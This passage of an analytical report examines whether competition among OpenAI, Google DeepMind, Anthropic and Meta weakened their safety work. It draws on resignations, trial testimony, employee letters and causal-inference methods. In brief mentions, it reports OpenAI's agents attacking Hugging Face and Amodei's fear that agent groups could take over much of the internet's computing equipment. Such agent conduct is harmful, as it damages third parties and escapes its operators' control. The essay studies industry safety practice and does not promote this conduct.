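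Credit is even harder to assign for papers that company staff wrote with outsiders. That list mostly leaves out such papers, a choice its author called "pretty bad". Strauss and colleagues divided credit by the number of authors, which is fairer but gives someone who supervised a project no more credit than someone who ran a single test. Companies also contribute things that don't appear in a list of authors, such as access to their most powerful models.

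According to the list, the value of a company's papers mostly reflects whether good researchers want to work there, not how virtuous the company is. Moves such as Leike's therefore change the companies' counts even when the research continues unchanged.

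## What insiders and executives say

Staff numbers, testing periods and paper counts show what a company did but seldom why, so outsiders depend mostly on what employees and executives say about motives. Some say that safety work lost out to other priorities. That alone doesn't show that competition was the cause, because even a company without rivals might prefer selling products to studying distant risks. Others blame competition directly, and a few executives argue that it has made the companies safer.

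### Why people left OpenAI

When Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that its "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). He had disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities for some time, and the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He blamed products rather than rivals. Sutskever, who left the same week, wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was both safe and beneficial. Either the two men judged the company differently or one of them was less frank in public.

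Kokotajlo, who had quit a month earlier, told Goldman that his colleagues were "individually giving up" rather than leaving in a coordinated protest. He suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to building AGI and not ready for the consequences, though he couldn't speak for all of them. He also described a chilling effect on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said that the communications and lobbying departments increasingly influenced what they could publish. He was already worried before the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he thought there was "no turning back" after Altman returned and three board members who focused on AGI safety lost their seats.

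Kokotajlo also said that employees' opinions depend partly on their incentives, so it is no surprise when a company concludes that humanity would benefit if it won the race to AGI. If he is right, competition can weaken safety work even when no executive orders a cut, because employees who believe humanity would benefit from their company winning will see delay as dangerous.

Kokotajlo was one of the few insiders to compare OpenAI's actions with its plans from before ChatGPT. In 2022, he said, the plan was to evaluate AGI's long-term risks, get companies to commit to responses, and use the results as a template for laws. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most powerful models, which he called "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. Some prominent researchers, including LeCun and the Google Brain co-founder Andrew Ng, thought that fears about AGI were overblown.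 If they were right, the departures matter less, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI's priorities changed.

Brundage, who left that October, gave milder reasons. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he called advising the company's executives and board essentially his dream job. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready for AGI, but he didn't expect OpenAI's leaders to disagree. According to McKay, in *Senior OpenAI Policy Leader Miles Brundage Departs the Company After Six Years*, Brundage wanted to influence AI from outside the industry and cited growing constraints on publishing his research. Fortune compared his difficulties with an earlier dispute in which Altman criticised Helen Toner, then a board member, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI.

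Kokotajlo and Brundage both complained about limits on publication, although they otherwise described OpenAI quite differently. Former DeepMind scientists complained of similar limits there. One former OpenAI employee wrote in an online discussion that distrust of the company's leaders was a significant reason for leaving, but that bad safety policies were not.

OpenAI mostly answered such criticism in general terms. A spokesperson told Goldman, for example, that "rigorous debate" about AI's risks was crucial.

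### Testimony under oath

In April and May 2026, a federal jury in Oakland heard Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who had largely funded the company when it began as a non-profit, claimed that Altman and Brockman had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders, according to Piedmont Exedra. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". Safety still came up, and lawyers could cross-examine the witnesses, which isn't possible with resignation posts.

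Rosie Campbell, who worked on AGI readiness, said OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined in 2021 and later became "more like a product-focused organization", according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She left at the end of 2024, after OpenAI disbanded two of its safety teams. She also testified that Microsoft released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed.

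The Bing example is more useful than a general complaint because it gives a model, a place and a missed review, which company records could confirm. But Microsoft released the model, so the example may show more about OpenAI's control over its partner than about OpenAI's own haste.

Under cross-examination, Campbell acknowledged that OpenAI had probably needed significant funding. She also said that Musk's company, xAI, probably had a worse approach to safety than OpenAI, according to a press report that Sarkari Forms republished. Both answers hurt the side that had called her, which makes the rest of her testimony more credible. Her testimony was also partly consistent with her 2024 farewell message to colleagues, which named the end of the AGI Readiness team as a reason for leaving but praised OpenAI for supporting neglected policy research.

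Tasha McCauley, who was on the board that dismissed Altman, testified by video that the directors had not been confident they were getting the information they needed, according to Courthouse News. She also accused Altman of dishonesty about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, including a false claim involving OpenAI's legal department. Her complaint was more about honesty than speed, but a board can't judge whether to delay a launch without reliable information.

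Stuart Russell, an AI researcher and expert witness for Musk, testified that the intense competition to dominate AI could itself be dangerous, according to TBS News' *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. As an outsider, he could explain the general risk but not why OpenAI had made a particular decision.

Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI argued that Musk was trying to slow it down to help xAI, and that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI while he thought he could control it, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Several witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had given up on safety to pursue profit. One of them, the company's chief futurist, said Musk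 had called him a "jackass" at a company meeting for questioning Musk's commitment to safety, according to Miller's *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (2026).

Altman's and Campbell's accounts can both be true. A company can need investors to pay for safety research and then neglect that research to build the products investors want. If Altman is right, falling behind a rival would also threaten the funding for safety work.

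### Two letters from employees

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published a letter about their freedom to criticise AI companies. They wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements" stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies, according to The Hill. Engadget reported that they asked companies not to retaliate against employees who raised safety concerns, to accept open criticism, to stop using agreements that forbid it, and to let staff warn the public and regulators anonymously. Six of the 13 withheld their names. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a familiar pattern in which a company dissolves the team of employees who speak out and says the team's work is now everyone's responsibility.

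A much larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, appeared on 28 July 2026. More than 1,200 employees, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories did not ask for a pause, but they warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research and that every company and country faced pressure not to slow down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

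In that warning, people with very different views of their employers testify directly about competition. Leike, who had left OpenAI in protest, signed it, as did at least three others whom Goldman had named as leaving the company in 2024. Mark Chen, who helped run OpenAI, also signed.

But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed this employee letter, as Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The table uses a copy of the launch-day list of 1,134 signatories, which the GitHub user akrolsmir saved as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

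| Company | Signatories at launch | Share of all signatories | Its leaders' position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | Amodei signed the letter |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | Altman said OpenAI helped shape the wording |
| Google | 191 | 17% | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in September that a slower pace was needed |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, rejected a coordinated slowdown in September |

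Most signatures came from the two companies whose leaders had backed the letter, although Google and Meta have far more employees. Signing may have been safer at Anthropic than at Meta. About 24% of the signatories withheld their names, compared with 46% in 2024. Signature counts are therefore a poor guide to how many employees at each company agree, and there appears to be no representative survey of the four companies' staff.

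The signatories also disagreed about what should happen next. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Schulman wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that competition can also improve safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, described how a careful company at the frontier might lead its rivals to become safer. Other companies can adopt the safety methods it publishes. Its analyses of AI's risks help the public oversee the industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented researchers, which gives rivals a reason to copy those practices.

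Amodei's main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. "Almost without fail", he wrote, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done this. He said customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

Written policies confirm some of this copying, since OpenAI acknowledged that parts of its safety framework paralleled Anthropic's. The hiring story rests on Amodei's word, and he didn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the mechanism but noted that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to praise its values, so rivals may overestimate how much a practice matters to recruits.

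Amodei also conceded that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks the safety gains don't justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's own standards far too low. He added that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts.

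Amodei claims that the industry is less dangerous with Anthropic than it would be without it. One version of Gan's model, in which every company adds its own risk, shows roughly how much influence that would take. Suppose three equally dangerous companies are joined by a fourth that is half as dangerous as each of them. The newcomer raises the total risk by a sixth, so it must make each of the others about 17% less dangerous to offset the risk it adds. If it also makes the others hurry, it must improve their safety by more. Nobody has measured Anthropic's effect on its rivals well enough to tell whether it offsets the risk Anthropic adds.

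### The argument over pace in 2026

By September 2026, Amodei no longer thought that competing on safety was enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and that companies must improve their models more slowly. AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet's computing equipment.

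Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second would need government support, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work without making them lose commercial advantage, which implies that a company that slowed down alone would lose some.

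According to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, Altman agreed the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators too. A day later he wrote that companies didn't need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law to begin this work. His firm promise was to admit evaluators, the step that puts a company at the least disadvantage because it can do so without falling behind its rivals' releases.

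Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind" because users won't want agents that ignore their instructions and companies are liable for the harm they cause (Business Today, *Meta’s Mark Zuckerberg says AI labs don’t need to slow down*). He said Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same (ABC News, *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach*, 2026). He also said Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving people rather than to AI that improves itself, and urged other companies to do the same (Mathur, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*, 2026).

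Zuckerberg's argument resembles Anthropic's race to the top, except that he thinks the market is enough. His argument is strongest for faults that customers notice. The attack on Hugging Face harmed a company other than the customer instructing OpenAI's agents, and Askell and colleagues expected market incentives to be weak for this kind of harm. Zuckerberg had also warned that delaying American models by even a month could help foreign competitors. If a month matters that much between countries, companies would presumably also worry about their rivals if they each took several months.

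Not everyone at Meta agreed with him. Shengjia Zhao, its chief AI scientist, had signed the July letter. In October, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta's progress had ended any hope of a coordinated slowdown, since a slowdown fails if one company refuses to join.

### How far to trust the testimony

The executives all had commercial interests in this argument. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that slows everyone can protect the leader. Amodei says that extra time in 2023 would have achieved little because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. His timing fits both explanations. Zuckerberg, whose company was catching up, had the opposite incentive. Musk's company was also behind Anthropic,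 yet he wrote that "Dario is right", so commercial position doesn't explain every executive's view.

Blaming competition is also convenient, because it makes a company's choice look like a necessity. Admissions that weaken the speaker's own case, such as Amodei's concession that a leading company speeds up the field, deserve more trust.

Public statements by current and former employees could overstate or understate the problems. People who are satisfied with a company's safety work are less likely to resign over it, so leavers' statements exaggerate how common dissatisfaction is. Leike joined Anthropic, a competitor, within weeks of criticising OpenAI, and at least two other former OpenAI researchers on Goldman's list now work there. But employees who stay, and leavers who still own shares, may lose money if they damage the company's reputation. Confidentiality agreements also keep some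 criticism private.

Leike, Kokotajlo and Campbell all say that OpenAI's attention moved from long-term safety towards products. They worked at the same company and could have influenced each other, but Altman and Brockman, in their reply to Leike, also put testing models under development ahead of theorising about future ones. The record of dissolved teams fits this account too.

The claim that cautious companies risk falling behind their rivals has broader support. Amodei, Altman and more than 1,200 employees have endorsed it, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote clauses about their rivals into their safety policies. But most of these statements describe competitive pressure only in general terms. Google's internal slides from the weeks after ChatGPT's launch are better evidence of motive, because Google wrote them for its own staff and linked its response to ChatGPT to specific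 changes in its reviews. The evidence that competition led OpenAI to make a specific cut in safety work comes mainly from anonymous sources who told the Financial Times why testing times had shrunk.

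## Can the effect of competition be isolated?

If competition reduced a company's safety work, the company would have done more of that work without competition. Nobody can observe a world in which the rivalry never intensified and everything else stayed the same, so researchers often approximate one with a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some companies and leaves similar ones alone. ChatGPT's launch fits this method poorly. Although it was sudden and its success surprised even OpenAI, it affected every frontier developer at once and changed much more than the rivalry between them. No published study appears to estimate how much competition has changed safety investment at real AI companies.

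### One event and four companies

*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of economists' methods, uses Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, as its main example. Some states expanded Medicaid and others didn't, so researchers can compare how insurance coverage changed in the two groups. ChatGPT's launch offers no such comparison because it affected every frontier developer. It threatened Google's advertising, led Anthropic to release Claude and gave Meta a reason to form a new product group. OpenAI chose the launch date, so the launch wasn't an outside event for OpenAI.

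Companies far from the AI frontier make a poor comparison group. A maker of industrial robots, for example, felt little pressure from ChatGPT, but its safety work is too different from Google's to show what Google would have done without that pressure.

The outcomes are also partly secret. Few figures on safety staff or testing time exist for 2022, and even recent facts are disputed. For example, Constantin reported that OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team. A study counting safety teams would have to record this one as open or closed, and with only four companies, that choice could decide the result.

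### What else the launch changed

ChatGPT brought AI companies money, users, public alarm and new regulation, and each of these can affect safety work even if competition stays the same. A chatbot with 100 million users needs more protection against abuse than a research demo. Askell and colleagues argued that regulation and liability can raise the minimum level of safety across an industry. Such a rise could hide a harmful effect of competition.

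More money could raise or lower the risk from AI. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn modelled firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In their model, if more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. If each firm gets more resources, AGI always arrives sooner, but the risk can rise or fall. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) similarly found that the effect of cheaper computing power on safety depends on whether extra computing power improves safety or performance faster.

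Even a perfect estimate of the effect of ChatGPT's launch would not isolate the effect of competition, because the launch could also have changed safety work through funding and regulation. Suppose the launch caused a company to add a net 20 safety staff. New money might have added 40 and regulation 10, while competition removed 30. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that competition had been harmless or even helpful.

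Comparing companies with similar funding, to remove the effect of money, would also remove some of the effect of competition, because funding was part of the rivalry. Microsoft's $10 billion deal gave OpenAI more money to spend on safety and also made it a stronger competitor to Google.

### Causes other than the launch

The total effect of ChatGPT's launch includes consequences such as new investment. To estimate that effect, researchers have to remove the influence of confounders, which are separate causes that happened to act at the same time.

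Rising model capability is a cause mostly separate from competition. OpenAI was probably testing GPT-4 by September 2022, before ChatGPT launched, although investment that followed ChatGPT funded some of the later progress. More capable models need more tests and make severe dangers seem closer, so even without a chatbot race, companies might eventually have written safety frameworks. Greater capability can also make testing look worse. Bova and colleagues wrote that tests might detect a danger late because of competition between developers or uncertainty about how quickly capabilities will grow, so a late detection could have either cause.

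The technology layoffs are easier to classify, because Meta announced its first round before ChatGPT's launch. But comparing Google and Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic, which kept growing, could still make ordinary cost-cutting look like a response to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 could be either a cause separate from competition or a consequence of it. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, later testified mainly about honesty, an issue that could have divided the board of a company with no rivals. But one of her examples concerned the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, and if OpenAI had been under less pressure to release products, its directors would have had fewer launches to disagree about. ChatGPT's success had also given employees with shares in OpenAI a stronger financial reason to want the company stable.

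Many of OpenAI's visible additions to its safety work came before the crisis of November 2023, and some of the clearest cuts came after it. OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 and its Preparedness team that October. In May 2024, it allowed one week for GPT-4o's catastrophic-risk tests and dissolved Superalignment. Someone who compared only 2022 with late 2024 would attribute both cuts to ChatGPT, although OpenAI had meanwhile lost three directors who focused on AGI safety.

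But competition was also increasing then. Google announced Gemini less than three weeks after the board dismissed Altman, and Anthropic released Claude 3 the following March. The dates alone can't separate the two causes, but they do show that OpenAI didn't cut its safety work across the board as soon as the race began.

### A difference-in-differences comparison

Economists often try to remove shared causes with a method called difference-in-differences. They measure the change in a more exposed company and subtract the change in a less exposed one. Anything that affected both equally, such as general public concern about AI, cancels out. In this invented example, the outcome is the share of employees who work on safety:

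| Company | Before the launch | After the launch | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed | 10% | 6% | −4 points |
| Less exposed | 8% | 7% | −1 point |
| Difference between the changes | | | −3 points |

The method assumes that without the launch, both companies' shares would have changed by the same amount (the parallel trends assumption). The more exposed company would then have ended at 9% instead of 6%, so the method attributes 3 points of its 4-point drop to its greater exposure.

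The method also assumes that the event had no effect before it happened. If companies were already hurrying because they expected a rival to release a chatbot, the "before" figures would include part of the effect. In the summer of 2022, Amodei was worried about setting off a race, so at least one company was thinking about rivals' reactions months before the launch.

### Spillovers, staff moves and different trends

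A spillover occurs when the event also changes the comparison company. *Difference-in-Differences Estimation with Spatial Spillovers* (2021) gives a formula for the result: the method measures the direct effect on the exposed group, plus any spillover onto that group, minus the spillover onto the comparison group. The −3 points in the example could therefore hide quite different effects:

| What would have happened without the launch | Effect on the more exposed company | Effect on the less exposed company | Estimate |
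|---|---|---|---|
| Neither share would have changed | −4 points | −1 point | −3 points |
| Both shares would have fallen by 2 points | −2 points | +1 point | −3 points |

In the second row, the launch led the less exposed company to keep more safety staff than it otherwise would have, perhaps because it wanted to attract researchers who disliked the race. *Difference-in-Differences in the Presence of Unknown Interference* (2025) reports that some published studies handle spillovers by arguing that they bias the estimate in a known direction, so that the true effect is at least as large as the estimate. That argument doesn't work here, because in economic models competition can either raise or lower safety work.

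Staff moves are an especially awkward kind of spillover because each move counts twice, as a loss at one company and a gain at the other. Suppose both companies in the example had 1,000 employees throughout. The more exposed one went from 100 safety staff to 60, and the other went from 80 to 70, with 15 people moving from the first company's safety team to the second's. If those 15 had stayed, the safety share of staff would have fallen by 2.5 points at both companies, and the estimate would have been zero instead of 3 points. Leike's move to Anthropic would distort a real comparison in this way.

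The companies also grew at different rates, which can make a change in safety share look like a change in priorities. Suppose OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both increased their safety staff by 27% a year, Zeki's estimate of the growth in DeepMind's total technical staff. DeepMind's safety share would have stayed constant, while OpenAI's would have fallen by more than a third in a single year because its technical staff nearly doubled.

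Even whether safety staff are measured by number or by share of employees can reverse the answer. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that when trends are parallel on one scale, they usually aren't on another. Suppose the more exposed company in the table grew from 300 employees to 1,000, and the less exposed one from 1,000 to 1,200. Safety staff would have risen from 30 to 60 at the first company and from 80 to 84 at the second. The estimate by share is still −3 points, but by number it is 30 minus 4, or 26 more safety staff. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different guesses about what would have happened without the launch.

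Because ChatGPT affected every company, a study could only compare companies exposed to more competition with those exposed to less. That requires a stronger assumption, that the less exposed companies would on average have responded to more exposure just as the heavily exposed ones did. *Early life exposure to measles and later-life outcomes* (2023), a study of a vaccine's effects, takes the equivalent assumption from work by Callaway and colleagues. Researchers usually can't test this assumption, and it is doubtful here because Google had a large advertising business to protect, while Anthropic had no public product and had presented itself from the start as a safety company.

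### Too few companies for statistics

With so few companies, the usual statistical tests can also give false confidence. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (2025), in *Inference with few treated units*, simulated data in which an event had no effect. A standard test should wrongly report an effect 5% of the time. With one unit exposed to the event and 100 unexposed, it did so 84% of the time. The rate was 35% with two exposed units and 15% with five. With a single exposed unit, the test cannot estimate how much such units vary by chance, so it often reports ordinary variation as an effect.

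A study of frontier developers wouldn't have 100 unaffected companies either. Suppose one of the four counts as highly exposed. Even if the launch had no effect, one of the four would have the largest fall in its safety share. If each is equally likely to be that company, there is a 25% chance that it is the exposed one. If two companies count as exposed, the chance that they have the two largest falls is about 17%. Researchers usually want a chance below 5% before they treat such a pattern as evidence.

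When only one unit is exposed to an event, researchers often use synthetic control, which compares that unit with a weighted average of others that matches it before the event. *Estimation and Inference for Synthetic Control Methods with Spillover Effects* (2019) warns that spillovers can bias this method even more than difference-in-differences, because the units that match best may also be those the event affected most. Anthropic might be the closest match for OpenAI because its founders came from there, but it also competes directly with OpenAI and has hired safety researchers from it. Researchers sometimes drop affected units from the comparison, but here that would leave no companies to compare with OpenAI.

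### Where researchers have measured competition

Better study designs are possible in other fields. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied scientists who compete to be the first to publish the three-dimensional structures of proteins. A public database of these structures gave Hill and Stein the four things they needed: projects similar enough to compare, a way to identify rivals, a measure of how important a project looked at the start, and an objective measure of quality.

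Hill and Stein compared projects at the 90th percentile of expected importance with projects at the 10th. The more important projects were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished these projects more than two months faster, but the quality of the work was 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference. Quality might also be lower because important proteins are harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. The link between importance and low quality was weaker in those groups, as expected if competition was a cause. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who believed they faced a lot worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

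AI safety lacks most of these ingredients. There is no agreed score for how carefully a company tested a model, and no group builds frontier models without caring about rivals. A survey experiment would be more practical. Researchers could describe the same model to employees of AI developers, randomly vary the date of a rival's launch, and ask how long they would test the model. The answers would show intentions rather than actual decisions, but the comparison would hold money, capability and public attention constant.

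*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses a real change in competition. Project Glasswing gave a group of firms access to the AI model Claude Mythos Preview, which helped them find security flaws in their own code. Outside researchers who had searched those firms' code suddenly faced a powerful competitor, while researchers who worked on other code were less affected. Many people therefore faced different amounts of new competition, which is close to the design that ChatGPT's launch lacks. But the study measures how many flaws researchers find, not how much a company invests in safety.

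The closest thing to an estimate of competition's effect on AI development comes from a game. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company. In every round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the winner received 100 units of play money. A winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything in a setback. The risk of a setback grew with the fraction of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

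With a maximum risk of 60%, the payoffs imply that two players who always choose Safe can each expect 59 units over nine rounds, compared with about 27 if both always choose Unsafe. But a player who always chooses Safe against an Unsafe rival can expect only about 5, so each has a reason to choose Unsafe if the other does.

Fernández Domingos and Han found that players were not significantly more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, contrary to their prediction. In analyses they had not planned in advance, the rival's behaviour mattered more. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

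The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were behind were estimated to be less likely to choose Unsafe again. Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what players would have done without competition.

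*Racing Dynamics*, an online research summary, does not give a direct estimate of competition's effect. It calls ChatGPT's launch a natural experiment and lists testing times for the years before and after it, but the table has no comparison group, and the only source for the numbers is another page in the same knowledge base. Some of the percentages are also wrong. For example, it claims that red teaming fell from 8–12 weeks to 2–4 weeks, a drop of 75 to 80%, but matching the ends of the two ranges gives 67 to 75%.

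### Different responses to the same shock

No experiment isolates the effect of competition, but differences between companies rule out some explanations. For example, competition alone can't explain why DeepMind's team working on long-term risks grew while OpenAI's comparable team shrank.

Comparisons within one company are more informative because its products share the same leaders, finances and public reputation. After ChatGPT's launch, Google planned to give factual accuracy and safety a higher priority in its search chatbot than in other products, even though the chatbot faced the most direct threat. If competition always lowered standards most where it was strongest, Google would have done the opposite. It probably had more to lose from a bad answer in search, which fits models in which customers punish poor quality.

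Google DeepMind's limits on publication allow another comparison within a single company. The embargo covered only "strategic" papers on generative AI, the field where it faced the strongest rivals. Competition explains that pattern better than a general shortage of money or staff.

### DeepSeek's R1 and Gemini 3

Later shocks avoid some of the problems with using ChatGPT's launch to isolate the effect of competition. By 2025 the public already knew about chatbots. The companies had also begun to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which provide a better record of what they did before each shock.

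On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a capable model that anyone could download for free. Over the next three months, OpenAI released its deep research tool weeks before publishing the system card, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. In the same period, both companies added clauses about rivals to their safety frameworks, and the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to evaluate its models.

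The timing fits a response to new competition, but there are other explanations. Eight months before R1, OpenAI had already compressed GPT-4o's tests into a week. The sources who blamed competition for OpenAI's short tests named Meta, Google and xAI, not DeepSeek. Donald Trump also began his second term as US president the day R1 came out, so political expectations changed at the same time.

DeepSeek's R1 should have put strong pressure on Meta, which also offered its models for free. Meta published its first safety framework about two weeks after R1's release, but the Paris summit deadline explains that timing better than R1 does.

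Google put pressure on OpenAI by releasing Gemini 3 in November 2025, after Gemini's monthly users had grown from 450 million in July to 650 million in October. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red" and said OpenAI would delay other work, including its advertising plans, to improve ChatGPT, according to Goldman. "Code red" was the highest of three levels of urgency, and OpenAI had already been at the middle one, "code orange". Drawing on The Wall Street Journal, Jacobs reported in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that OpenAI was also delaying health and shopping agents and a personal assistant called Pulse. Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and set up a daily call for the people responsible for ChatGPT.

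Every delayed project on that list was a commercial product. This suggests that a company under pressure can give up other new products before it cuts safety work, though OpenAI may also have transferred safety staff. During its "code red" of 2022, by contrast, Google moved people from Trust and Safety and sped up product reviews. Both companies faced a similar threat, so competition alone doesn't determine what a company gives up.

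Altman's goal of having ChatGPT answer a wider range of questions bears directly on safety. OpenAI could have achieved this by removing pointless refusals, which would not make ChatGPT less safe, or by letting it answer dangerous requests it used to refuse. Testers could tell these changes apart by asking the versions from before and after the memo the same harmless and harmful questions. They would need access to the old version, which outsiders often lose when a company updates a chatbot.

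In the memo, OpenAI also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week. It must have planned most of that model's testing before the "code red", so the time allowed for testing is weak evidence of the memo's effect. Models that OpenAI started testing in 2026 would be better evidence.

Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would not isolate the effect of Gemini 3. Anthropic was probably less exposed to Gemini, because it depends more on business customers than on the consumers Gemini was winning. But Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) noted that Anthropic narrowed its own promise to delay dangerous models in February 2026, during a dispute with the Trump administration. Anthropic had refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Defense Department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling the company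 a supply chain risk. The difference between the two companies' changes would therefore also reflect any effect of that dispute.

Combining several shocks would give researchers more observations, but from the same four companies. The companies also learn to expect new shocks. After ChatGPT, R1 and Gemini 3, a developer may keep its testing short all the time, in which case no single launch would produce a visible change.

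### Outcomes that competition and public attention affect differently

Another approach is to look for outcomes that public attention and competition should affect differently. Public attention should encourage companies to do safety work that outsiders can see, while competition should discourage work that delays a release or helps a rival.

| Outcome | Likely effect of competition | Likely effect of public attention and regulation | What happened |
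|---|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Shorter | Longer | Much shorter at OpenAI |
| Publication of methods that rivals could copy | Less | Little effect | Less at OpenAI and Google DeepMind |
| Written safety frameworks | More or less, depending on whether companies copy or undercut each other | More | All four companies adopted one |
| Published tests for bias | Less, if customers don't ask for them | More or less, depending on the political climate | Less across developers |

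Safety frameworks can't be used to isolate the effect of competition, because public attention and regulation would have produced them anyway. Neither can the decline in bias tests, which developers' staff blamed on both politics and a lack of commercial value. The fall in publication is better evidence of competition's effect, particularly at DeepMind, where scientists said the company wanted to protect its lead. But it mainly shows that competition made companies more secretive about their methods.

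Testing time is the most useful of the four. Public attention should have lengthened OpenAI's testing windows, and new money could have paid for more testers, yet the windows shrank. If attention and money alone would have lengthened a window by two weeks, but it shrank by ten, then other forces must have shortened it by twelve, and the observed fall would understate their effect.

OpenAI's testing got shorter partly because the company had automated many of its tests. But automation doesn't explain why it apparently skipped fine-tuning tests on newer models. Competition therefore probably shortened the testing too, though nobody can say by how many weeks.

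This comparison works best for models released before July 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face that month, OpenAI introduced safety requirements that slowed its releases. Longer testing since then could result from what the company learned from the attack, even if competition is as strong as before.
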